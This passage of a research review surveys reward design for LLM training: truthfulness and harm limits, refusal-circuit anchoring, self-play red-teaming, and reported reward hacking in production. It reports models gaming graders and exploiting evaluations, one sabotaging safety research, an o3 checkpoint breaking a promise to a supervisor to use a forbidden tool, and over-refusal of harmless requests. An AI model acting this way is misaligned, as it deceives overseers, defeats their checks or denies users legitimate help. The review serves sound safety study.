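A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their theory can treat a response with any falsehood as an error, although they note that degrees of error would be more natural. Used as a reward, this all-or-nothing rule heavily penalizes long answers. If a response makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, all of them will be true only 36% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the model would score higher on average by abstaining, even though 19 of the 20 claims are likely to be true. It could also cut the response to 13 claims, which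 would raise the chance that all of them are true to 51%.

Rewarding the share of claims that are true creates a similar problem. A detailed answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 0.9, while a single safe sentence scores 1. The model can therefore raise its score by saying less, just as a model can satisfy a limit on false statements by always abstaining.

Summing claim scores instead of averaging them removes the incentive to be brief. If each true claim adds 1 and each false one subtracts *c*, the detailed answer scores 16 when *c* = 1, and the single sentence scores 1. The model should include a claim only if its chance of being true exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), the same threshold as for a short answer. But the model can also raise its score by padding the answer with obvious facts. A long list of true statements about Paris would outscore a short, correct answer to a question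 about when to visit. A reward for long answers therefore has to measure relevance and useful detail as well as truth, and each extra measure is another proxy that the model can exploit.

Confidence rewards can also apply to individual claims. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a method by Zhang and co-authors (2026) in which the model states its confidence in every sentence and receives a logarithmic score based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Used alone, this score has the same weakness found in the short-answer experiments. The model can score close to the maximum of 0 by giving almost no confidence to a sentence that is certainly false, or near certainty to an obvious truth. Difficult, useful claims, whose truth is less certain, score lower.

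### The need for a trusted checker

All these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. TruthRL compares answers with a reference, KARL uses the correct answer to decide whether a question is solvable, and the unanswerable mathematics problems are useful only if they really have no answer. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting its true chance of satisfying the checker. That equals its chance of being right only if the checker makes no mistakes.

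When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model in TruthRL with a rule-based checker, the error rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the model abstained on the other 96.4% of questions and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording could cause this. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts only 60% of its right answers. Only 48% of its answers are then marked correct, so with a penalty of 1 for each answer marked wrong, its expected reward is higher if it abstains.

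A lenient checker has the opposite effect. If it accepts all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, guessing has a positive expected reward whenever the true chance of being right is above about 17%. The model therefore learns to answer even when it is probably wrong, although the reward is meant to penalise wrong answers as much as it rewards right ones. A majority-vote label would also accept any misconception that most of the model's samples share.

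Even a perfect fact-checker does not establish that a model is honest, because the model could abstain on a question it can answer and get the same reward as if it did not know the answer. Rewards for admitting misconduct address dishonesty more directly, but they also require a way to find out what the model did.

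## Experiments that limit harm

There is no reference answer for judging whether a reply is harmful, as there often is for factual questions. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and either train a cost model on human judgements or try to protect the parts of a model that produce refusals. A model can also satisfy most limits on harm by refusing far too much, so an experiment needs to report unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

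### Separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Peking University, set the pattern for this work by having annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the conventional method, annotators choose which of two answers they prefer overall, and developers train one reward model on the choices. When a question is dangerous, annotators then have to weigh an answer's usefulness against its danger. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

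The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels. If *y*₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr).$$

Here *C* is the cost, σ converts a number into a probability, and *s* is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which makes zero a natural limit for developers to set.

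During training, the multiplier followed the rule

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit}).$$

With a step size α of 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by 4%, while a multiplier of 5 rises by 22%. The multiplier therefore rises and falls fastest when it is large, which helps it respond to a sudden rise in harm but can also make it overshoot.

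The researchers ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. In each round, the current model wrote answers, people labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to expose weaknesses in the latest model, and they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. People labelled answers in every round, so this was not strictly a self-training loop, but the fresh labels let each new cost model learn from answers that the previous one misjudged. The cost model's accuracy on test answers fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two. Harm may have become harder to recognise, although the prompts had also changed.

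The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above the starting model for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%.

The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model trained with the multiplier still did better in GPT-4's comparisons. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should come close to the multiplier's result, and the seven values tested were far apart, so the test mainly shows how much trial and error a fixed weight requires.

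### What later guarantees cover

*Safe RLHF* limits only the average cost, and it offers no assurance that the finished model meets even that limit. Chittepu and colleagues supply the missing assurance. They divide the prompts into two parts and train on the first under a deliberately strict limit:

$$\text{mean cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\le\tau.$$

The factor *K* shrinks as the batch and the test set grow. Because training checks the limit many times, a model is more likely to pass by chance, so the researchers multiply the usual statistical margins by four for the batch and two for the test set. The finished model then answers the second part of the prompts. If the upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developers can keep the model they had.

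According to the theorem, the procedure has at most a probability δ, chosen by the developers, of returning a model whose true average score from the cost model exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that the test prompts are independent, that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, and that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The last assumption is reasonable for a large test set, and using Hoeffding's inequality replaces it with the assumption that scores fall within a known range. The assumption about users is harder to defend because people rephrase requests that a model refuses.

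Returning no model counts as safe, so a procedure that never returned a model would satisfy the theorem. The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, but it does not limit the chance that a model is unsafe given that it passed the test. For example, if training produced an unsafe model every time, a test with δ = 10% could let one in ten through and stay within the guarantee, yet every model the developers received would be unsafe.

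Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 10%, and none returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, a true failure rate of 10% would produce this result only 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that the strict training limit worked but give little evidence of how well the test catches bad models. In another experiment, the researchers used Llama3.2-3B and tried five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. In one run per method at each limit, their method met all five limits and *Safe RLHF*'s method missed the two strictest.

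Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the moving multiplier, which they regard as a source of instability. They fix the weight λ and apply the penalty only while the average cost is above the limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi\;R(\pi)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;C(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

*R*(π) and *C*(π) are the policy's average reward and average cost. The penalty is zero below the limit, so the model gains nothing from becoming even safer. The paper's theorem states that if rewards never exceed *R*max in size and λ is at least *R*max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and a developer accepts an overshoot of 0.1, λ has to be at least 100 for the theorem to apply. The bound still holds for any harmful shortcut the model might discover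 later, because no shortcut can earn more than the maximum reward.

The proof assumes, without saying so, that the safe policy's reward is at least zero, while the theorem allows rewards down to −*R*max. With negative rewards, the weight has to be twice as large. The guarantee also applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and to an average over answers. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they do not enforce the limit on each answer.

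They also did not use the theorem to choose the weight, which they set by trial. Their costs run from 0 to 1, with a safety threshold of 0.5. If rewards reached 15, the theorem would guarantee that a weight of 30 keeps costs from exceeding the threshold by more than 0.5, but every policy meets that limit because costs cannot exceed 1. In practice, a weight of 30 brought all the plotted answers below the threshold, but many borderline answers lost much of their helpfulness. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to adversarial prompts above the threshold.

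In the same paper, Pandit and colleagues criticise the cost model from *Safe RLHF*. With *k* answers to a prompt, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs to rank but only *k* safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. They construct a case in which five answers are enough to give a safe answer a positive cost, just because another answer is safer. However, their example fixes the safest answer's cost. If training could lower that cost too, it could keep the ranking without pushing the other answer's cost above zero.

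The practical evidence is stronger. The older cost model scored a reply as unsafe even though it called an illegal plan dangerous and told the user not to attempt it, apparently because of the reply's vocabulary. The model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a model trained with *Safe RLHF* as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. *Safe RLHF* had also tested a plain classifier, which improved harmlessness much less than the combined model did, so the quality of the labels may matter more than the form of the loss.

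Human judges compared the new method with *Safe RLHF* on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new method's answers in 677 cases and the older method's in 455. For helpfulness, they preferred the new method's in 602 cases and the older method's in 503. The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fixed penalty contributed anything.

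### Three treatments inside a self-training loop

These methods start from prompts and labels that people supply. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, instead added safeguards to two loops that had none, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, and compared the results with those of the unmodified loops. EVOL-RL uses GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning on tasks that the model generates. One safeguard was a penalty from a cost model, and the other was a penalty on changes to internal features linked to refusal.

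The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, they refused 96% to 99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. They had clearly learned some caution, whereas the pretrained models in the study by Shao and colleagues may have had little. Without a safeguard, their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70% to 75% by step 500.

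To find the features to protect, the researchers used transcoders, small networks that re-express the activity inside each layer of a model as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They scored each feature *f* by its contribution to a refusal:

$$\text{attribution}=\frac{\partial\log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f}\times f.$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and each extra unit would raise the log probability of refusal by 0.3, its score is 0.6. Liu and colleagues computed the scores on 1,429 prompts from three datasets and kept the features that scored highly in all three. They call these features, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total, the safety circuit.

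They then tested whether the circuit causes refusals. Setting its features to zero in the Llama model cut refusals on AdvBench from 96.2% to 48.7%, while doing the same to randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. The circuit therefore contributes to refusals, but other parts of the network must be able to produce them too, since the model still refused almost half of the requests with the circuit switched off.

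During training, the method compares the circuit's activity on 64 reference prompts with its activity in the original model, and charges for the difference. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty on the model's output, this one leaves more than 98% of the features free. Liu and colleagues call the charge a KL divergence, although a feature's activation is a single number and not a probability distribution. In one version they treat the activation as the centre of a bell curve with spread σ, which turns the charge into a squared distance:

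$$\frac{(f-f_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If σ is 1 and a feature drifts from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.125. If it drifts twice as far, to 1.0, the penalty is four times as large, at 0.5.

The table shows refusals on harmful requests. The first three rows come from EVOL-RL.

| Model and length of training | Before (%) | After, no safeguard (%) | After, with anchoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 500 steps | 99.04 | 69.85 | above 95 |
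| Gemma-2-2B, 500 steps | 98.65 | 75.38 | above 95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 500 steps | 96.22 | 72.13 | above 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | – | 69.85 | 98.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 98.65 | 61.24 | 95.81 |

Anchoring barely reduced task performance. Gemma-2-9B scored 64.58 with it and 64.72 without it, and after 5,000 steps the smaller Gemma model scored 45.37 with it and 45.82 without it. The cost-model penalty prevented part of the fall in refusals but also reduced the gains on the task. Liu and colleagues plot the penalty results without stating the numbers.

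This is good evidence that a safeguard inside the loop can prevent the decline, since the runs started from the same models and used the same training. It is weaker evidence that cost models are the worse safeguard. The penalty came from the *Safe RLHF* cost model, which Pandit and colleagues found reacts to vocabulary, and the researchers gave it a fixed weight instead of using a multiplier as *Safe RLHF* does. They also do not specify which prompts the cost model scored. If it scored only mathematics and programming answers, it had almost no harm to detect, and the differences between its scores would have been mostly noise that interfered with the task reward. A fairer test would include harmful requests in the training batches and use a better cost model.

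The paper gives conflicting weights for the anchor, 0.1 in the main comparison and 0.8 in a later section. The later section also reports that the Llama model's refusal rate reached only about 90% at a weight of 0.5, so 0.8 fits better with refusals above 95%. The figure of 69.85% appears for two different models, and no whole number of refusals out of 520 produces it. It could be an average of repeated tests, but two such averages would be unlikely to match exactly. The general pattern doesn't depend on this figure, because the other models' refusal rates fell by similar amounts.

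The choice of weight matters because the model may also refuse harmless requests. At a weight of 0.8, it refused up to 18% of 1,000 such requests. Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 daily requests are harmful. Raising the refusal rate for those from 70% to 95% would prevent 25 harmful answers a day, but at the 18% rate the model would also refuse about 1,780 harmless requests, some of which it would have refused anyway. Refusal was also the only measure of safety, so a model that refused blatant requests but gave harmful advice in response to subtler ones would have passed.

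The paper also states a theorem that if the anchor's penalty stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most a constant times √ε. The proof assumes that the circuit controls refusal, because it treats the probability of refusal as depending mainly on the circuit's features, although Liu and colleagues write that the theorem does not need this assumption. The assumption is doubtful, since almost half the refusals remained in the experiment that removed the circuit. The penalty also has a fixed weight, which does not guarantee that it stays below any particular value.

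### Self-play that trains safety

Self-play can also train a model directly for safety if one copy looks for requests that produce harmful answers and another learns to respond to them safely. This removes the need for a fixed list of dangerous prompts, which can become too easy as the model improves.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three copies of the same Qwen3 model in turn. An attacker rewrites harmful requests, a defender responds, and an evaluator sorts the responses into unsafe answers, plain refusals, and answers that are both safe and helpful. The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several different models and for keeping the meaning of the original request, and it loses reward for repeating itself. An attacker trained without this repetition penalty, and against opponents that never changed, almost stopped varying its output. It succeeded 98.2% of the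 time against one weak model but 0.2% of the time against a stronger one, so a defender trained against it would have learned very little.

The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. This reward has the same form as the three-way truthfulness reward in *TruthRL*, with refusal in place of abstention. If a group of four responses contains one unsafe answer and three refusals, GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of +0.58, so the model learns to refuse. If the group contains one safe, helpful answer and three refusals, each refusal gets −0.58, so the model learns to give safe, helpful answers instead of refusing.

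The 50% threshold also applies here, and it may be too low for dangerous subjects. A larger penalty for unsafe answers would raise the threshold but also strengthen the incentive to refuse.

After ten rounds, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.4% of the time on one safety benchmark, down from 13.9%, and 4.6% on another, down from 31.5%. Other abilities hardly changed:

| Defender | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
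|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.28 → 47.81 | 54.73 → 55.02 | 67.40 → 65.21 | 82.62 → 83.16 |
| 8B | 49.71 → 51.00 | 61.27 → 62.72 | 68.12 → 70.73 | 85.28 → 84.80 |
| 14B | 55.87 → 56.15 | 64.33 → 64.93 | 71.67 → 71.56 | 86.70 → 85.72 |

Seven of the twelve scores rose and five fell, with the largest loss being 2.2 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward for helpful answers protected the model's usefulness. These tests can't confirm that, because none is designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model would refuse.

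The evaluators differed widely in accuracy. On a test set of 3,000 responses, the 14B evaluator improved from 97.0% to 98.2%, while the 4B evaluator improved from 48.2% to only 56.2%. The smallest defender therefore trained on rewards from an evaluator that misclassified more than four in ten test responses. Even the 98.2% may be too high, because the researchers kept only responses on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed the hard cases. The evaluator also learned from the votes of several other models, so the loop still depended on models trained outside it.

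Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use one model with one set of weights for both attack and defence. An outside language model scores each response from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. If the score is *s*, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-s}{4}.$$

The attack and defence rewards always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues combine them in a single objective, with a weight λ on the attack reward, so the total equals λ + (1 − λ) times the average defence reward. With λ = 1, the total is constant and no policy can improve it. With a smaller λ, the model could raise the total by writing weak attacks. The method makes sense only if training credits each role for its own text, so that attacks improve only because of the attack reward.

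The system also keeps a pool of past failures for the model to revisit. Each item's priority is its shortfall from the maximum reward plus a bonus that shrinks with every visit, so persistent failures come up often but rare ones are also included. The system removes an item once the model handles it well enough. Revisiting failures guards against a common weakness of self-play, in which a model forgets how to handle old problems as its opponent moves on to new ones.

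Training used 5,000 harmful goals. Six established attack methods succeeded against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time, and between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time after self-play. On Vicuna-7B, an older model, self-play reduced the rates to between 2.6% and 8.8%, though some existing defences did better than self-play against particular attacks.

The defence reward gives a bare refusal and a thoughtful redirection the same score, and all the training goals are harmful, so a model that refused everything would always earn the maximum defence reward. Attack success rates would be close to zero both for such a model and for one that has learned to recognise danger, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

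### Refusal as the cheapest way to meet a limit

Over-refusal is a form of reward hacking when a limit on harm causes it, because the model meets the measured limit without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. How much reward the model loses by over-refusing depends on which prompts the task reward covers. In *Safe RLHF*, the reward model scores helpfulness on the same prompts as the cost model, so an unnecessary refusal loses reward. In a loop that trains on mathematics, a model loses no reward for being unwilling to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, because no such question appears in training.

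In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. Most safety datasets contain requests with a single, harmful purpose. Every safe answer to such a request is some kind of refusal, so the safe answers hardly differ in helpfulness, and the model cannot learn from them how to be safe and helpful at once. Instead, it learns a stock refusal as a shortcut. When the researchers sampled answers to such prompts, more than 30% received the lowest of five helpfulness grades. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not produce better ones.

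A Llama 3 model was trained on safety and helpfulness data in several ways, using direct preference optimisation. Harmlessness was measured as the rate of harmless responses on AdvBench, and helpfulness as the win rate on ordinary instructions.

| Training data | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| Safety only | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.00 | 68.32 |
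| Both, one after the other | 99.81 | 39.56 |
| Both, mixed together | 99.52 | 54.41 |

For both runs in the last two rows, the researchers chose the training answers from 16 samples per prompt and did not use rewritten prompts. But mixing the two kinds of data gave almost 15 points more helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came from the order of training, which let later data undo what the model had learned earlier.

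The proposed remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompts so that they have more than one purpose. For example, a prompt might ask for help with a household budget and with cheating an insurer. A good answer helps with the budget and declines to help with the fraud, so refusing the whole prompt is no longer the best safe response. A language model writes several versions of each prompt, and the model in training answers each version many times. The method keeps the versions that produce both safe and unsafe answers, then selects the one with the widest gap in reward between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one. Those two answers form the training pair.

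With mixed training on another pair of datasets, MORA reached 96.54% harmlessness and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%. The closest alternatives had harmlessness rates of 94% to 95% and win rates of 69% to 70%. (The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67%, which understates its lead, because the two figures average 87.84%.) Another test added truthfulness as a third aim and trained on the aims in sequence. MORA's Llama model scored 72.53% on TruthfulQA, compared with 66.58% for the strongest competing method overall, so rewarding safety and helpfulness together did not obviously reduce truthfulness.

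The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of purposes in a prompt, because MORA also added 5,856 new examples written with the help of a language model. Rewriting the same prompts without adding a second purpose would have been a useful control. Huang and colleagues also measured harmlessness on blatantly harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, so a model could do well on both and still refuse questions in between, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Rewriting also cannot remove the conflict in an entirely harmful request, because full compliance is harmful and anything less is not what the user asked for.

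A more direct remedy is to add a second limit, on how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model then cannot meet both limits by refusing everything or by complying with everything. If it cannot distinguish harmful requests from these harmless ones well enough, no policy it can learn will meet both limits, and both multipliers will keep rising. Developers would then know that the model needs better examples of the difference, since a heavier penalty on either error would only produce more of the other.

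## Evidence from the training of large deployed models

Companies that train large models combine more rewards than most experiments do, but they rarely publish controlled comparisons. Their reports still show which combinations developers choose and describe faults that small, short experiments may miss.

### Disclosed reward mixtures

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with a mixture of rewards. For mathematics, programming and logic, it used simple rules to check the final answer or ran the code against tests. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the model being trained tends to exploit them in large training runs. For general requests, which no rule can score, DeepSeek used two learned models, one to score the helpfulness of the final summary and the other to score the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.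 A further reward for reasoning in a single language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

In this recipe, the type of prompt determines most of the reward, so the reward for a mathematics answer rarely involves a trade-off between correctness and harmlessness. The balance between the two depends on how many prompts of each type the model is trained on, and when. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general prompts and their learned rewards only in the final 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the number of steps restricts optimisation, much as Moskovitz and colleagues do by capping the reward.

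Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) uses rewards for all three aims. Programs check tasks with definite answers. One judge model looks for factual claims that the supplied context does not support, and another judges responses to adversarial prompts. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria. Moonshot keeps updating this self-critic on tasks with verifiable results, an external check that self-rewarding language models lacked. The method assumes that skill at judging checkable answers carries over to answers nobody can check. The criteria also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and the Kimi team acknowledges that this may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The self-critic may therefore encourage the same overconfidence that a reward for correctness alone can produce.

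Both companies released their models' weights, so outsiders can test the finished models. But without the training data and reward models, outsiders cannot repeat the training with one reward removed to see what changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outside checks depend on the access they grant. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes a dispute over that access. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations would work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether training encouraged them to. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in December that OpenAI had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied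 that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer. He said that evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo can ask for more.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. But the terms limit what the public will learn, because OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and redact confidential material from Apollo's final report. A single run would also reveal little about the rewards OpenAI used in other stages of training.

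### Reward hacking in production training

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), published by Anthropic, directly tests what happens when production rewards are faulty. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production pipeline that were chosen because a model could cheat in them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in ways the reward had never targeted, including attempting to sabotage safety research.

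Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a chat-only safety test would have missed much of the problem. Inoculation prompting worked better. It tells the model during training that exploiting the scorer is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but is less likely to generalise from cheating to other misconduct. The experiment shows what faulty rewards can cause, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model information about cheating and selected environments vulnerable to it.

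Anthropic has since acknowledged, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving deployed models, that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The company is now fixing or removing training environments that reward such behaviour. It hypothesises that updated environments partly explain improvements in newer models, and provides some supporting evidence.

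Outside measurements suggest that hacking rates differ greatly between current models. The startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploited faults in evaluations instead of doing the assigned task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 50.9% for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

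Even low hacking rates matter when an agent has many chances to cheat. Over 50 independent opportunities, a rate of 0.8% gives a 33% chance of at least one hack, and a rate of 4.1% gives an 88% chance. The benchmark compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show which rewards or safeguards explain the differences in their hacking rates.

### Models that side with their grader

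A reward-hacking model may have learned only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. A grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model or an automatic test. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically, so their scores do not distinguish them.

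Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader prefers one coding style while the developers prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If *f* is the first style, the grader gap is

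$$\operatorname{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\operatorname{rate}_f(\text{developers prefer } f).$$

A model that uses the style 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second has a 30-point gap in the grader's favour. Using two copies matters because documents about a coding style could make any model use it more. That effect is roughly the same in both copies, so subtracting one rate from the other largely removes it. The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

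As a check, they trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. It also found a grader gap of 86 points for a model that another group had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 points for the same model without that training.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps changed little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

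The most important test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

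In the right-hand condition, the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed at all costs, so the late version was honest there because it followed the grader despite what it had learned about its developers. Before any of this fine-tuning, the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents claiming that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, as one would expect if training had already taught it the same thing.

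These versions of o3 were not the model that OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the effect or hidden it, since a reward-seeker can learn that the grader rewards honesty in situations that look like safety tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, but it suggests that the conditions for reward-seeking exist outside OpenAI.

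The effect may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. This was a student project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result. Reward-seeking might require a more capable model or longer training, or might depend on the tasks and graders that OpenAI used.

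### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that its designers never meant to reward, as long as the trait tends to occur in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. If *z* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and *w* is the factor by which training changes an answer's probability, the change in the trait's frequency is

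$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z).$$

Suppose 10% of answers mention the grader, and training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02. The formula is the same whether mentioning the grader caused the higher scores or merely occurred in better answers. Lu and Jiang's covariance law has the same structure, with a second reward in place of the trait. Soubki and colleagues report that their estimates closely tracked the trait changes they measured in models trained with GRPO.

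*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, breaks such changes down into the training pressures that cause them. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model and reaches a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

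A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut to a high score, which is initially 10,000 times as likely as working out what the grader rewards. Each time a strategy succeeds, training increases its weight by 2%. Over 1,000 updates in a single environment, both strategies grow equally, so the shortcut remains 10,000 times as likely. If the same 1,000 updates are split evenly across ten environments, each shortcut succeeds in only 100 of them, and its weight grows about sevenfold. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all ten environments, so its weight grows about 400 million-fold, and it ends up roughly 5,500 times as likely as any one shortcut.

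This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. It also leaves out a third strategy, which is to do what the developers intended. Variety favours this strategy too, because it also works across environments. Which general strategy the model learns depends on how common each was at the start and on how often graders reward something other than the intended behaviour. Removing faulty environments makes graders reward the intended behaviour more often, but when they do, the reward cannot favour one strategy over the other. Varied training is therefore a poor defence against reward-seeking, although it works well against narrow tricks.

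### Rewarding beneficial behaviour on a few prompts

If undesired traits can spread beyond the tasks that reinforced them, desired traits might too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with prompts where good behaviour was rewarded.

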